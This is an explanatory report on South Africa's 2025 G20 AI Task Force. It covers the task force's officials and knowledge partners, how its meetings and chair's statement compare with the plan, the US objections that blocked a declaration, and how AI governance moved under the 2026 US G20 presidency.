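In its address to the ministers, the South Centre praised South Africa's leadership and welcomed both AI for Africa and the TPAF. It particularly commended the task force's attention to data governance, and supported countries' right to regulate AI to secure fairness and accountability. It also wanted the United Nations to keep a central role in AI governance. The chair's statement welcomes UN resolutions but calls more generally for cooperation among governments and other participants.

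A shorter South Centre notice (2025) mentioned "fair remuneration for data contributions", which is closer to the concept note's position than compensating only rights holders.

The South Centre also praised a passage on bias and on data inequalities that "perpetuate invisibility and discrimination", but the task force's section of the published statement and its data annex contain no such passage. The South Centre also welcomed "equal participation of all nations", where the published text has "meaningful participation". It may have been partly assessing an earlier draft with stronger language on inequality than the text South Africa issued.

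## Who ran the task force, and when did it meet?

South Africa's communications department, the DCDT, ran the task force with help from the foreign affairs and science departments and a group of outside "knowledge partners". No public document names a co-chair or a secretariat. Officials met in February, April and June 2025, and ministers ended the process in Cape Town on 30 September with a text that South Africa issued in its own name. The United States took over the G20 presidency two months later, and there is no sign that it kept the task force going.

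### The officials in charge

Alfred Mashishi, the DCDT's deputy director-general for international affairs and trade, chaired the first meeting, according to CAIDP. Indiplomacy, a news site that drew on an account from the foreign ministry, also names him. No chair is on record for the later meetings.

Three people in the department ranked above Mashishi. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, led its staff. Deputy Minister Gungubele opened the April and June meetings and greeted her by name at both. Malatsi, the minister, opened the closing session in September. The opening speaker did not necessarily chair the meeting, and no published account identifies who chaired in April or June.

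Officials from the foreign affairs and science departments took part in the first meeting. The foreign affairs department mattered because anything the task force wanted in the leaders' declaration had to go through South Africa's sherpa, Zane Dangor, who worked there. There is no record of whether he attended the task force's meetings.

South Africa probably chaired the AI task force alone. In its concept note, the South African G20 Presidency named itself and Germany as co-chairs of the Compact with Africa, a scheme to attract private investment, but named no co-chairs for any of the three task forces.

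The task force had no secretariat of its own, since the G20 itself has no permanent one. The DCDT presumably did the staff work. When South Africa's term ended, there was no G20 office to keep the task force's papers or follow up on its promises.

President Ramaphosa also gave a role to an outside economist, Mariana Mazzucato of University College London. The South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa appoints Professor Mariana Mazzucato to G20 Taskforce* announced her as a technical expert to the G20 presidency and the president's special representative to the task force on growth. She was also to contribute to the AI task force and support three working groups on trade and finance. Mazzucato had advised Ramaphosa since 2019 and co-chaired the expert group for Brazil's climate task force in 2024. Her main job was clearly the growth task force. The available accounts of the AI task force's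 meetings do not mention her, and its closing statement does not list her among those it thanks.

### What the knowledge partners did

The DCDT had no secretariat, so it relied on knowledge partners for much of the written material. In the DEWG, which the same department chaired, partners ran workshops and produced policy recommendations, research papers, toolkits and guidelines, according to Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda*. Government delegations then commented on the proposals and negotiated the final text. The task force used its partners in a similar way, most visibly for the policy facility and the papers on data governance.

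The G20 AI Task Force thanked nine partners in its closing statement: UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the OECD, the ITU, the International Labour Organization, the UNDP, the African Development Bank, Research ICT Africa and the University of Pretoria. Six of them also appear in the DEWG's acknowledgements. The World Bank, which the presidency had named as a backer of AI for Africa, is not on the task force's list.

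Research ICT Africa worked closely with the DCDT on both bodies and described itself as the only knowledge partner from Africa. That seems to conflict with the University of Pretoria's place on both lists. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the think tank's year of G20 work, so two other member countries indirectly paid for some of the presidency's expertise. Alison Gillwald, who led that work, also co-chaired the T20's task force on digital transformation. She therefore helped the presidency prepare its texts while leading a group of think tanks that made recommendations to it.

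### Planned and actual meetings

The presidency's calendar listed four meetings of the task force. This is how they compare with later reports:

| Meeting | Planned | Held |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13–14 February, online | 25–26 February, online |
| Second | 11–12 April, Gqeberha | April, Gqeberha; in session on 11 April |
| Third | 13–14 June, Hoedspruit, Limpopo | June, Limpopo, probably in Polokwane; exact dates unconfirmed |
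| Fourth | 17–19 September, Cape Town | No public report found |
| Ministers | Not in the calendar | 30 September, Cape Town |

Under the calendar, the task force would have met a week before the G20's foreign ministers gathered in Johannesburg on 20 and 21 February. Because of the delay, the foreign ministers expressed support for a body that had yet to meet. Lamola (2025) noted in *Chair's Summary of the First G20 Foreign Ministers' Meeting* that delegations had asked for specifics on how the task forces would operate. South Africa presented its plans for the AI task force four days later. According to CAIDP, every G20 member, which would include the United States, welcomed the initiative, but CAIDP does not list who attended.

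The April dates are nearly certain. The South African government's media invitation, *Minister Solly Malatsi invites media to the G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, listed both the DEWG and the task force for 7 to 11 April. Rediff's *G20 Must Engage Broader Community on AI*, an Indian news report dated 11 April, covered Gungubele's opening speech. The task force may have met again on Saturday 12 April, as planned, or finished a day early. The invitation also referred to a "Digital Economy Working Group Task Force on AI", which may be the source of the muddled name the government's news agency used that week.

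Sources disagree about where the task force met in June. The calendar listed Hoedspruit, a small town near the Kruger National Park, for both the task force and the DEWG. Research ICT Africa, which took part, places the June meetings in Polokwane, the provincial capital. Polokwane seems more likely, because a participant's account is better evidence than a calendar drawn up months earlier, and the two bodies had shared a venue in April. But Research ICT Africa was writing mainly about the DEWG, and Gungubele told the task force only that it was meeting "in the heart of Limpopo", the province where both places are located.

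The September meetings departed furthest from the plan. The officials' meeting scheduled for 17 to 19 September left no public record, so the DCDT may have cancelled it, moved it or held it without publicity. The digital ministers met later than planned. G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy* still lists the planned dates of 25 and 26 September alongside the actual ones. *G20 Digital Economy Ministers’ Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2025), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), confirms that the digital ministers met on 29 September and the task force's ministerial session followed on the 30th.

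Under the original calendar, the task force would have held its last meeting before the DEWG began its final negotiations. Instead, the task force's ministers met the day after the DEWG's declaration failed.

### How the DEWG lost its declaration

The fullest account of that failure is Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses*. Delegates met in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September to go through a draft ministerial declaration paragraph by paragraph. The United States had no one in the room but delivered a statement by video link at the start, disagreeing with substantial parts of the draft. It saw little value in negotiating line by line and recommended that South Africa issue the text as a chair's statement.

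The other delegations negotiated anyway, and after four days everyone present accepted a text. On 29 September an American representative "effectively vetoed" the text at the ministers' meeting. South Africa then issued it as a chair's statement, as the United States had proposed a week earlier.

The negotiations weakened the text even though they produced no declaration. Research ICT Africa's staff had helped prepare a draft with stronger language on human rights, marginalised communities and the representation of the Global South. Delegations diluted much of this language in search of consensus, often by returning to phrases from earlier presidencies. When the consensus collapsed, there was no opportunity to restore the original language, so South Africa was left with a compromise text that lacked unanimous support.

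Research ICT Africa's regret is unsurprising because it had a stake in the draft. Its *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) also overstates the loss by contrasting the chair's text with "a binding commitment", since a ministerial declaration would not have been legally binding either. The loss was that South Africa could no longer tell a later presidency that its own ministers had agreed to the text.

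Research ICT Africa does not list the passages the United States objected to, and no American text of the statement appears to be public. But the United States had already made its general position known at the Paris AI summit in February, two weeks before the task force first met. Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

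### Did the same thing happen in the task force?

The task force's text also ended as a chair's statement, but no public account describes an American objection in the task force itself.

South Africa had wanted a declaration, and in June Gungubele was still telling delegates about their contribution to "the final G20 ministerial declaration". By 30 September, the South Centre was expressing support for "the Chair's Statement" in its address to the ministers, so participants seem to have known the form of the text before the session ended.

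The statement's wording also suggests a late change. Most of its sentences report what "the meeting" recognised or encouraged, as a chair's summary would, but a few use "we", as in "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". These look like remnants of a draft written for all the ministers to adopt together.

The American veto on 29 September probably settled the matter for both bodies. The task force's statement includes the DEWG's text as an annex, so the United States was unlikely to endorse it the day after rejecting that text. Other countries may have objected too. Research ICT Africa wrote afterwards that "key G20 Member States" had not supported South Africa's agenda, but it did not name them or distinguish between the task force and the DEWG.

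The AI task force was one of twelve bodies or meetings that ended with chair's statements, according to G20 South Africa's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025). Others included the Digital Economy Working Group, health, education and energy. The document also lists nine that adopted negotiated texts, including the food security task force, tourism, culture and employment.

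The energy ministers were more open about their disagreement. Seventeen countries endorsed the chair's summary, and the presidency reported that the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had not. The AI statement does not list which governments supported it, so readers cannot tell how many did.

### The leaders' declaration

The task force gained wider backing on 22 November, when the G20 leaders welcomed its work in their Johannesburg summit declaration and commended South Africa for advancing global discussions on AI. They also reaffirmed the 2019 AI Principles and recognised the role of the United Nations, "alongside other relevant existing fora", in promoting cooperation on AI.

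The leaders' wording on the two main deliverables differs slightly from the statement of 30 September. They "welcome" the launch of AI for Africa, which the ministers' meeting had only "acknowledged", but "note" the policy facility, which that meeting had welcomed. They also weakened the promise on computing power from "We will promote access" to "We encourage the promotion of access", which doesn't specify who should promote it.

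The leaders did not ask anyone to continue the AI task force or report on its results. They did commit to reviewing progress on the food security task force's recommendations, and agreed to keep discussing the future of the finance-health task force as needed.

The United States boycotted the summit and took no part in drafting the declaration. When the other leaders adopted it over American objections, the White House accused South Africa of weaponising its G20 leadership, according to Reuters' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025). Ramaphosa's spokesperson replied that the text "can't be renegotiated". Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reported that every member except the United States and Argentina supported the declaration.

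South Africa had changed its approach since September, when it let one member's objection in the DEWG reduce an agreed text to a chair's statement. In November it published a leaders' declaration without two of the 21 members. Lamola justified this by saying that the G20 "cannot be paralysed on the basis of the absence of someone who was invited", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025). That argument works better for a summit that the United States had boycotted than for a ministers' meeting where the US representative had spoken against the text.

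The declaration gave the task force the support of most of the world's large economies, but not of the United States, which would take over the G20 presidency nine days later and decide whether to continue the work.

### AI under the American presidency

The United States began its G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and cut back the forum's work. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

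AI remained on the G20 agenda after the cuts but moved to a different setting. On 1 and 2 September 2026, the Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted an "Innovation Ministerial" in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

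This time the ministers agreed on a text. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement is on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" but does not list them, so it is unclear whether every member was there.

The G20 ministers wanted each country to set its own policy on emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing them. They did not create a new body for AI. They also adopted the Carolina Principles, which favour investment in research, faster commercialisation and the use of existing regulations where possible. The G20 (2026) separately published nine "AI Prosperity Objectives", which deal mainly with training workers and students to use AI.

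Neither the ministers' statement nor the objectives mention the 2025 task force, AI for Africa or the policy facility. Both acknowledge the G20's earlier work on AI but name only the 2019 AI Principles. Some of the task force's subjects reappear, including AI in public services, fair payment for rights holders and "data free flow with trust", but these are common topics in AI policy, so their return does not show that the Americans were building on South Africa's work. The African focus is gone, though ministers encouraged help for developing countries in drafting and administering intellectual property rules.

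After the Johannesburg summit, the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that the United States could become a "rule-taker" if the rest of the world agreed on a vision for AI without it. That has not happened so far within the G20. Less than a year later, the United States won consensus on a text close to its own position. Other members kept some of their preferred language, such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI, and a clause allowing governments to take part in international discussions.

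The task force's remaining work therefore sits outside the G20, mainly with UNESCO and the African Union. In its list of successes, the outgoing presidency said that AI for Africa would train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff, reach another 2,000 teachers and students, and support 1,500 researchers through an incubator. These figures, which were not in the ministers' statement, make it possible to check the initiative's progress, but the list gives no deadline or funding source.

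The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists innovation through technology as one of the summit's three themes and describes the aim as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone".
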